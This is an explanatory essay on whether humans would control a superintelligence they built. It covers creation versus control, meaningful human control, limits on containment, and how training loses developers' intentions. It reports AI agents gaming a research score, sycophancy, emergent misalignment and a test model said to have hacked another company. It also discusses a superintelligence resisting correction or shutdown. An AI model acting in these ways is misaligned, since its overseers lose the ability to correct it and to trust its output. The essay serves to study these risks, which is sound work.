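# Would a ruling superintelligence be "created by us"? Creation, control and the loss of humanity's place as the most intelligent species

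## What the question asks and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a human product. Engineers write the software, companies pay for the computers that run it, and people wrote most of the text that today's systems learn from. Many commentators conclude that because humans make AI, humans will control what becomes of it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues along these lines in *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), reprinted by the trade site AIwire. He describes AI as mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He regards the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, because evolution primed animals, but not computers, to fight for survival.

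The inference is much older than current AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued against it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a popular belief that a machine "which man has made must remain continually subject to man", so that people can interfere with it and change its policy at any time. He thought the public should give up this belief entirely. Andreessen's reason would not have reassured him, because it concerns motive, and Wiener's concern was that a machine with no will of its own can still do damage while carrying out the purpose its makers gave it.

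The inference does no harm for a hammer or a dishwasher, since the owner can stop using it. It matters most for a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or group of systems, that greatly outperforms humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) by observing that humans owe their dominance to cleverer brains, and so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, he writes, the fate of humans would depend on the machines. But he adds that humans have an advantage that gorillas never had: "we get to build the stuff".

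Bostrom writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence that would protect human values. In practice, he expects it to be quite difficult to control what a superintelligence would do, which he calls the control problem. He also thinks humanity will probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. His book begins with a story on this theme, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, in which a flock decides to raise an owl to help with the nests and flies off to look for an egg before anyone has worked out how to tame owls. The few sparrows who stay behind to study taming find it very hard, especially with no owl to practise on.

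Other writers give more weight to the builder's advantage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that chimpanzees did nothing to deliberately steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas humans will be able to control many aspects of the process that produces new intelligent agents. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, contrast AI with the arrival of far more intelligent extraterrestrials, in which case the human future would depend entirely on what the visitors happened to want. With AI, humans will create their own successors, so they "may have the ability to influence their goals". Muehlhauser and Bostrom chose "may" deliberately because they consider encoding human values in a machine a challenging problem. On this stronger version of the inference, making a thing gives the maker an opportunity to shape it, but the maker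 may not succeed, a possibility that Andreessen's list doesn't address.

### Four meanings of "created by us"

The question is difficult partly because "created by us" can mean at least four things. It can mean causal origin, which is only that the thing would not exist if someone had not made it. It can mean authorship of the design, where the makers chose the features that matter and the thing came out as they chose. It can mean control of the outcome, where the makers determine what the thing does and what follows from it. And it can mean responsibility, where the makers have to answer for what it does.

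In the ordinary case of a forty-year-old woman and her parents, causal origin holds completely, because she would not exist without them and no later event can change that. Their authorship is more limited. They did not pick her genes or her temperament, and some of what they taught her took hold in ways they never intended or did not take hold at all. They also do not control what she does. If she decides to move abroad, they can argue with her, but she can still go. If she embezzles money from her employer, a court will try her and not her parents.

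The example of the daughter shows only that causing something to exist does not by itself bring authorship or control. AI developers plainly differ from parents in one respect: they choose the system's structure, the data it learns from and the behaviour that training rewards, and they can discard the result and start again. Someone who infers control from creation can therefore accept the example and reply that AI developers also have a good deal of authorship, and that authorship brings control. That reply may be correct for a particular system, but supporting it takes more than the fact that the developers made the system. It takes evidence about how much of the system's behaviour they really chose, and about what they can do if they later find they chose badly.

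"Us" is also ambiguous. The people and organisations that design, train and release an AI system are a tiny part of humanity. A company could keep complete control of its system while almost everyone else had none.

### Control, alignment and rule

Control over an AI system can take two forms. Control by design is fixed before release, and means that the system behaves as it does because its makers wanted it to. Continuing control is the ability to correct, redirect or stop the system after release. Someone who posts a letter has control by design over every word in it but no continuing control. A taxi passenger has continuing control, because they can change the destination or ask to get out, but had no part in forming the driver's character or skills. People who say that AI is under human control often do not specify which form they mean, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence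 for the other.

Two more terms, alignment and corrigibility, describe properties of the system. Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues and what somebody wants, and the word means little until we say who that is. A sales system that misleads customers to raise its maker's profits may be well aligned with the maker but badly aligned with the customers. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. It connects the two forms of control, because makers who build a corrigible system use their influence before release to keep their influence after it. Corrigibility matters most where alignment has failed, since makers have less to correct in a system that already pursues what they want.

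Some definitions of superintelligence are slightly stricter than others. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition does not specify what the system is made of, whether it is conscious, or whether it holds any power.

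A "ruling" superintelligence has power as well as intelligence, but the extent of that power could vary widely. At most, it could decide everything. Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, quotes his definition of the term as enough technological superiority "to achieve complete world domination". A system in that position might still leave most decisions to people. A superintelligence might instead settle only a few large matters, such as which weapons may exist or how much energy each country gets. In the weakest form of rule, human governments would carry on and the system would hold only a veto, which it would sometimes use to block their decisions.

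Even a narrow veto can be serious. If a superintelligence interfered only with attempts to switch it off or alter it, people would govern themselves in every other respect but would no longer control the system.

Ruling does not require a formal title either. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters. The master wanted a slave who was both clever and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that such a slave must often have dominated his master's actions while legally remaining the master's property.

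### From Butler to Good

People worried about creating their own rulers long before computers existed. In 1863 Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humans in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He thought humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

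Butler thought it reasonable to suppose that "the beneficent rule of the machines" would leave humans better off than before, because machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he thought this dependence also weakened human control, because every year more people spent their lives looking after machinery. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and added that if this proved impossible, it would show that servitude had already begun. The letter is partly playful (it touches on courtship between steam engines), and it is hard to say how literally he meant it. Still, it describes humans creating machines and losing control of them without any machine having to rebel or even form a plan.

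By 1951 the machines in question were computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) proposed to educate a machine in order to show that machines could think. Its teacher would be a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who had built it could keep it running and return it to an earlier state if it seemed to have gone wrong, but could not help teach it. Turing separated the roles to prevent fraud. He thought that arranging the machine's experiences so that it grew into "a previously intended form" would be almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He also suggested adding a random element to its choices, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. For Turing, then, a convincing demonstration of machine intelligence required the maker to deliberately give up some say in what the machine became.

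Turing closed the talk by predicting that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave little argument for the last step. He mentioned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but he did not explain why greater intelligence would lead to control, or why the machines' builders could not prevent it. In another remark from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined that people did keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that humans as a species would still "feel greatly humbled", so he already saw that humanity could lose its standing even if it kept control.

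Wiener supplied some of the missing argument. He pointed to existing programs that played checkers (draughts) and learned from the record of earlier games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that it had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control". Taken alone, the example proves less than that phrase suggests, because the defeated programmer could still turn the machine off. It does refute the idea that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it.

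His better argument is that, to prevent a disaster, people must be able to stop the machine and also find out in time that they should, and a fast machine may finish before they do. Wiener imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory carried out its instructions exactly. From cases like this, Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The weaker continuing control becomes, the more people depend on the other form of control, getting the design right beforehand.

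The statistician I. J. Good had a similar idea a year earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he expected that people would one day hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and that either utopia or human extermination might follow, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He proposed controlling the machines through their design, writing that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

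Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more hopeful. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that the machine could design still better ones, and so would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Its makers, then, would not yet know how to control it and would hope to learn this from the machine itself. But they could trust what it told them only if it were already docile, and Good's proviso includes no explanation of how it would become so. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

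### Where AI stands in late 2026

No superintelligence exists, as CBS News reported in September 2026 in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, a survey of expert opinion that followed a public resignation at the AI company Anthropic. The experts disagree widely about how far off it is. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS that humans are "getting so close to being outsmarted", and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. CBS also describes a recent loss of control on a smaller scale, in which a model that OpenAI had made and was testing went rogue and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. One incident with a far weaker system cannot settle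 what would happen with a superintelligence, but it shows that a company can make a system and still fail to control it.

Until someone builds a superintelligence, its future is also in human hands in the sense that people can decide not to build it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes this case and calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". It proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, said they planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Their position assumes that humans control whether superintelligence is built, but it doesn't support the idea that humans would control it afterwards. Sanders argues for a ban on the grounds that AI is already escaping the control of the companies that make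 it.

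## What a maker needs in order to control what it makes

If a company wants its AI system to do something and the system does it, the company may still not be in control, because the system might have done the same thing whatever the company wanted. A better test is counterfactual. A maker controls an outcome to the extent that the outcome would have changed to match if the maker had wanted something different. Mere influence doesn't require this match. A hiker who starts a rockslide by kicking a stone would have started a different one with a harder kick, but she could not have chosen which rocks fell.

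A thermostat passes this test easily. If the owner sets it to 20°C, the room settles at 20°C, and if she had wanted 18°C, she would have turned the dial and got 18°C. She can also change the setting later. Her control is limited because the boiler can't heat the room to 60°C, so the test measures control by degree.

Someone who binds heirs through a will has control by design but, after death, no continuing control. Suppose a man leaves his house to his niece on condition that she never sells it. If he had preferred a charity, the charity would have got the house. He can rewrite the will while he is alive, but after his death he has no wishes left that could make a difference. If the cliff under the house then starts to crumble, he would surely have wanted his niece to sell, but the condition still stands because it depends on what he wanted the day he signed the will.

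How much control parents have over a child varies from trait to trait. Parents who want their daughter to speak Welsh can speak it at home, and she will probably learn it, but if they want her to share their politics, their wish may push her toward opposing views.

For a superintelligence we have to apply the test twice, first to what its makers wanted while they were building it and then to what they want now. Suppose it sets out to eliminate a disease, as they hoped. Would it have pursued a different goal if they had wanted one while building it? Would it stop if they changed their minds today? If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the makers are in the position of the man who wrote the will, except that they are still alive to see the condition enforced. Both answers could also be no, if the system's goals happened to coincide with what the makers wanted. The makers would then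 have alignment without control. They might be happy with this for years and discover that they had no control only when they wanted something different.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have developed a stricter version of this test, originally for autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and the term still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a detailed definition. They argue that control requires more than a human presence, since someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in the process but controls very little of it. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

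Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so that it would change if they did, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, such as whether children are present at a target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. In one of their examples, a viewer sees Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer won. When play resumes, Federer wins again, so the viewer's belief is true. He still doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

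A machine can be right by luck in a similar way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and made no mistakes on new pictures. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good test score therefore doesn't show makers what a system is responding to. They find out only if they vary the right feature of the test cases, and they may not know in advance which feature that is.

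The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

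Tracing also addresses a weakness in the simple counterfactual test. A system that could persuade its makers to want whatever it was about to do would always appear to be obeying them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail tracing to a brainwashed or manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to their own.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. In another of their examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her, so the weapon is under meaningful human control, and she is culpable. The philosopher Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must instead track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an action, whatever motivates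 the person in charge. By that standard, the commander's weapon would seem not to be under meaningful human control. But his reading also moves the theory away from control in the everyday sense, because a superintelligence that perfectly tracked what was right could disregard its makers' wishes whenever they were wrong.

### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for one action. A driver turns the wheel because she wants to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work tomorrow. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and immediate, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general and usually further off in time, like the plan to get home safely. Laws and social norms are at the distal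 end of the scale, and they often express the reasons of people other than the driver.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car tracked the driver's proximal reasons well. If he had pressed the brake in time, it would have stopped. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car had no adequate way of responding to that, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane once he ignored its warnings to pay attention. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more human control, and that more automation can increase control if it makes the system respond better to what people ultimately want.

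This conclusion is good news for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence, since such a system should be much better than a car at working out what people ultimately want. But distal and proximal reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule under which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They illustrate it with a fictional driver, John, who comes across an accident late at night and tries to drive on. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the law obliges him to. They do not insist that cars should work like this, and they leave open which reasons should take priority. Still, humans do control the car in the story, but they are the legislators rather than John.

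*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends the distinction to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf. In its example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. She might have declined any one of the meetings it declines in a week, because the slot was taken or the topic was marginal. But most of the people it turns away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she considers supervising them a central part of her job. If she approved each message herself, the agent would be no use to her, and she might still miss the pattern. Baum and colleagues suggest that she write down her distal reasons in advance, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, and then inspect the results and revise the document.

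In ordinary life, it is often enough to track distal reasons alone. A train passenger wants to be in Leeds by noon and has no views about braking distances, but she and the railway company agree closely on what it means to be in Leeds by noon. People agree much less on what it means for humanity to flourish, so a superintelligence that tracked only that aim would have to choose an interpretation itself. It would also have grounds to override, as John's car did, any particular instruction that it judged to conflict with the aim, including "stop". Its makers would have set its general direction and could do nothing more. To keep the power to stop it, they would have to include that power among the distal reasons, as a norm that the system may not set aside for the sake of a better result. Baum and colleagues make a similar provision with their hand-back conditions, and they present advance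 instructions as a complement to intervention during the task.

A superintelligence would probably fail the tracing condition before the tracking condition. Greater intelligence can help with at least part of tracking, since a more intelligent system is better at recognising human reasons, though it may not act on them. But tracing depends on people's understanding, which does not improve when the system's abilities do. A failure of tracing also makes a failure of tracking harder to notice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, so someone must be able to verify that it is.

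### Control without prediction

This worry is not decisive, because people can understand a system without predicting everything it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position, because chess has too many positions. If they had stored the moves they thought best, the program would have played no better than they did. To build a program stronger than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves, but they were still justified in expecting those moves to tend to lead to a win.

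Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write the story he had proposed about a superhumanly intelligent character. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program becomes more capable, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play chess as well as it did by making those moves. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through the program's calculations with pen and paper. That is true in principle, but it would take impossibly long.

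Arbital makes the idea more precise with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each program's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed and become more pessimistic. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you expect to win sooner. So you can learn something from knowing what Deep Blue is aiming at, and how well it plays, that you can't learn from your estimates for its individual moves.

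Deep Blue's programmers also pass the counterfactual test. If they had wanted the program to lose, they could have reversed how it judged positions, and it would have lost through moves they could not foresee. They controlled the result without controlling each move, much as the owner of a thermostat controls the temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on.

This works in chess for reasons that do not always hold elsewhere. The rules completely specify what counts as a win, and anyone who knows them can check a finished game in seconds. The programmers could therefore play many games, count the wins and change the program when it lost. Chess is also confined to a board. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do within the game, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

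In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives an example from outside chess. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. The streets are much messier than a chessboard, but the goal is still easy to state and check. The passenger also relies on many things he never has to mention, such as his friend not driving along the pavement to save time, because his friend already cares about them.

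An open-ended goal such as making people's lives go well has no clear test of success, as chess has in checkmate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the makers of a general AI could not check its behaviour in every situation, because they cannot foresee all the situations it will meet. The makers would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, for example as acting so that no humans come to harm, and then verify what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is an awkward kind of assurance, and compare it to an engineer promising that an aeroplane design is very safe when he has no idea whether the plane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They find it hard to see what other guarantee would be possible, and they insist on some way to tell a trustworthy assurance from wishful thinking.

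The chess argument therefore carries over to only some of the work a superintelligence might do. If it wrote a mathematical proof in a formal language, an ordinary computer could check every line. If it designed a drug, doctors could test the drug in trials, though these would take years and might miss rare or delayed harms. If it redesigned a country's constitution, people might wait decades for the results and then disagree about whether they were good. Ruling is mostly work of this last kind. Vingean confidence also applies only to the goal the system really has. If that goal differs from the one its makers meant to give it, greater capability makes the wrong outcome more certain.

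### How many responses a controller needs

A different doubt about control concerns the number of things a controller can do. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" here simply means the number of distinct possibilities. If *D* is the number of different disturbances that can occur, and *R* is the number of different responses available to the controller, then the number of different outcomes, *O*, cannot be brought below *D* divided by *R*:

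*O* ≥ *D* / *R*

The law rests on an assumption, which is that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose a lock-keeper wants to hold the water in a basin at a certain mark. The river can bring it in at any of 12 levels, from 0 to 11 centimetres above the mark, and her gate has 3 settings, which lower the water by 0, 4 or 8 centimetres. She leaves the water alone when it arrives 0 to 3 centimetres high, lowers it by 4 when it arrives at 4 to 7, and lowers it by 8 when it arrives at 8 to 11. The water then always ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres above the mark. She can't get fewer than these 4 outcomes however she uses the gate. With 12 arriving levels and 3 settings, she must use at least one setting for 4 or more levels, and because a setting lowers them all by the same amount, they end up at different heights. To hit the mark every time, she would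 need 12 settings.

The law looks discouraging when we apply it to a superintelligence instead of the river. The system could act in vastly more ways than its makers could respond to, so they could not hold the outcome to the one they wanted.

One reply is that a controller needs variety only for the outcomes it cares about. If the lock-keeper only cares that the water stays less than 4 centimetres above the mark, all 4 remaining levels are equally acceptable to her and 3 settings are enough. Similarly, makers need enough responses to keep a superintelligence out of the outcomes they consider unacceptable, not an answer to every sentence it might write. They can also delegate. A homeowner picks one temperature and lets the thermostat handle the weather. The law still holds, but the thermostat supplies most of the variety. Baum and colleagues describe how people supervise automation in a similar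 way, by planning the task and instructing the machine beforehand, stepping in when necessary and learning from the result.

Ashby's assumption can fail, sometimes in the controller's favour. If the lock-keeper cuts an overflow channel at the height of the mark, any extra water runs off, and all 12 disturbances end in the same outcome without any adjustment. A working off switch likewise produces the same result whatever the computer was calculating, so nobody needs a separate switch for each calculation. Requisite variety therefore does not show that people cannot control something more complex than themselves. But they do need to know which outcomes are unacceptable, and the delegate or switch they rely on has to keep working when the system it controls is highly intelligent. Using a delegate partly shifts the question of control to the delegate, since the makers now need it to track their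 reasons.

### What computability theory rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which appeared in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue for a mathematical limit on control that no amount of variety would remove. They suppose that people have written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm. They argue that even then, people could not be sure of containing a superintelligence.

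Their argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can do this. Roughly, if one existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, making the prediction wrong.

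Alfonseca and colleagues define a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), which would determine whether running program *R* on data *D* will harm humans. The proof that no such function can work for all programs goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program *T* that does no harm itself, with any input, and write a new program that first runs *T* and afterwards does something harmful.
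3. The new program harms humans only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, and Harm would solve the halting problem.
5. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof rules out a test for harm that works for every possible program. Roman Yampolskiy, who is very doubtful that people can contain powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". No general method can decide whether any given program will stop, but a program that counts down from ten to zero clearly will. Similarly, the lack of a universal test for harm leaves open whether someone could prove that a particular system is safe.

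Makers choose what to build, so they do not have to accept arbitrary programs. They could run only systems that come with a proof of safety, which would not require them to solve the halting problem. This rule would exclude some safe systems that nobody can prove safe, and the makers would lose whatever those systems could have done. The proof would also have to cover any programs that the system writes or runs. If a superintelligence ran every program someone gave it, its makers would again face the general problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

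The greater difficulties are practical. A proof of safety needs an exact definition of harm. Nobody has one, though Alfonseca and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument. The proof also depends on assumptions about the world in which the system will act, and it may not hold if they are wrong. Finally, people must understand the program's structure well enough to reason about it. Engineers can design a small program with this in mind and write the proof alongside the code. But today's leading AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, rather than from instructions that developers write line by line.

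## How developers' intentions reach a trained system, and where they are lost

Suppose the makers of an AI assistant want it to tell users the truth, even when a user has just stated a false belief. A programmer writing ordinary software turns an intention into instructions, and if the program misbehaves, she can look for the faulty instruction. But nobody knows how to write honesty as a list of instructions. The makers of a large language model, which learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, instead describe the behaviour they want, gather data and reward the model for coming close. They then rely on what it has learned to carry over to conversations that nobody tested.

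### From a written intention to a score

Developers often start by describing their intentions in a document. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude using a published "constitution" that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. The developers choose every word, so their authorship is nearly complete at this step. But no document covers every case. A rule in favour of honesty doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct a widower who misremembers the year of his wedding. The person or AI model applying the rule during training has to decide, and may not decide as the developers would have.

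The model does most of its learning in pre-training, where it is trained to predict the next word in text from the web and other sources. Developers choose the sources but can't read them all. The text includes the words of honest experts, but also those of flatterers, swindlers and fictional villains. To predict what these characters will say next, the model has to be able to imitate them, so it acquires many characters that its developers didn't intend.

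Makers then try to bring out the character they want. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain that this works very well when human evaluators can tell whether behaviour is good or bad. Since people can't rate every answer, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. A standard formula, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) use in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, converts the scores that the reward model gives two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

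*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, whether or not the preferred answers are true. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and the assistant will learn to agree, even though the developers who chose the raters and wrote their guidelines did not choose that preference. Researchers call this failure sycophancy.

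A system can also raise its score in ways its makers never considered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with help from a weaker one, and scored them on how well the strong model then did. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weaker model and told the strong one to pick the most common answer, because that was usually right. On a task that involved predicting whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Neither agent did the research that the score was meant to measure. Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify these entries because its staff still understood what the agents had done.

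Makers have the least control over the optimisation. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time in whichever direction improves the score. Makers choose the procedure and how long to run it, but not the final numbers, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same score. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only on subjects its raters know well could look identical to those raters, so training on their ratings would not favour the first over the second. Similarly, the wolf classifier passed its tests even though it had learned to detect snow.

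### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe such systems as "grown, not crafted" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Lawfare's review explains, engineers arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures. Training then sets the values of those numbers. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, these systems are code running on computers but violate many assumptions people make about human inventions. One is that the maker can open an invention up and point to the part that does a particular job. A developer can print every parameter of a model and still not know which ones make it flatter people.

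According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this and other premises that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible*, a critical review, that the book only partly explains some of its premises. The fact that developers grow their models supports the narrower claim that they cannot learn a model's dispositions by reading their own design.

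But people have long had considerable control over things they grow. Shepherds who knew nothing about a dog's brain bred dogs to herd sheep by watching each litter at work and breeding from the best. AI developers have much better tools. They can save a copy of a model at any stage of training and return to it later, ask it the same question a thousand times, or alter one part of its internal activity and see what changes.

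The shepherd succeeds because he can recognise good herding and because the grown dog will work on the same sort of hillside as its parents. The makers of a superintelligence, by contrast, might be unable to judge its work, and it would meet situations no earlier system had met.

### Side effects of a narrow lesson

Training a system to behave in one way can also change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

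In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either good or bad answers to them. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on good advice showed no such change. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for developers to filter out of training data.

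Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is just a number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Because so little information was enough, they suggest that training drew on a character the model already contained. One of the models trained this way referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

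To look for such characters directly, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, including one they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary copy of GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in already misaligned copies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four openly available models and induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers by strengthening single components. They then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text connected with these components, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The developers in these experiments chose the narrow lesson, but old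 stories in the pre-training data seem to have influenced what the model learned from it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report further evidence that a model's earlier training matters. They used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that the fine-tuning damaged alignment much more on some questions than on others.

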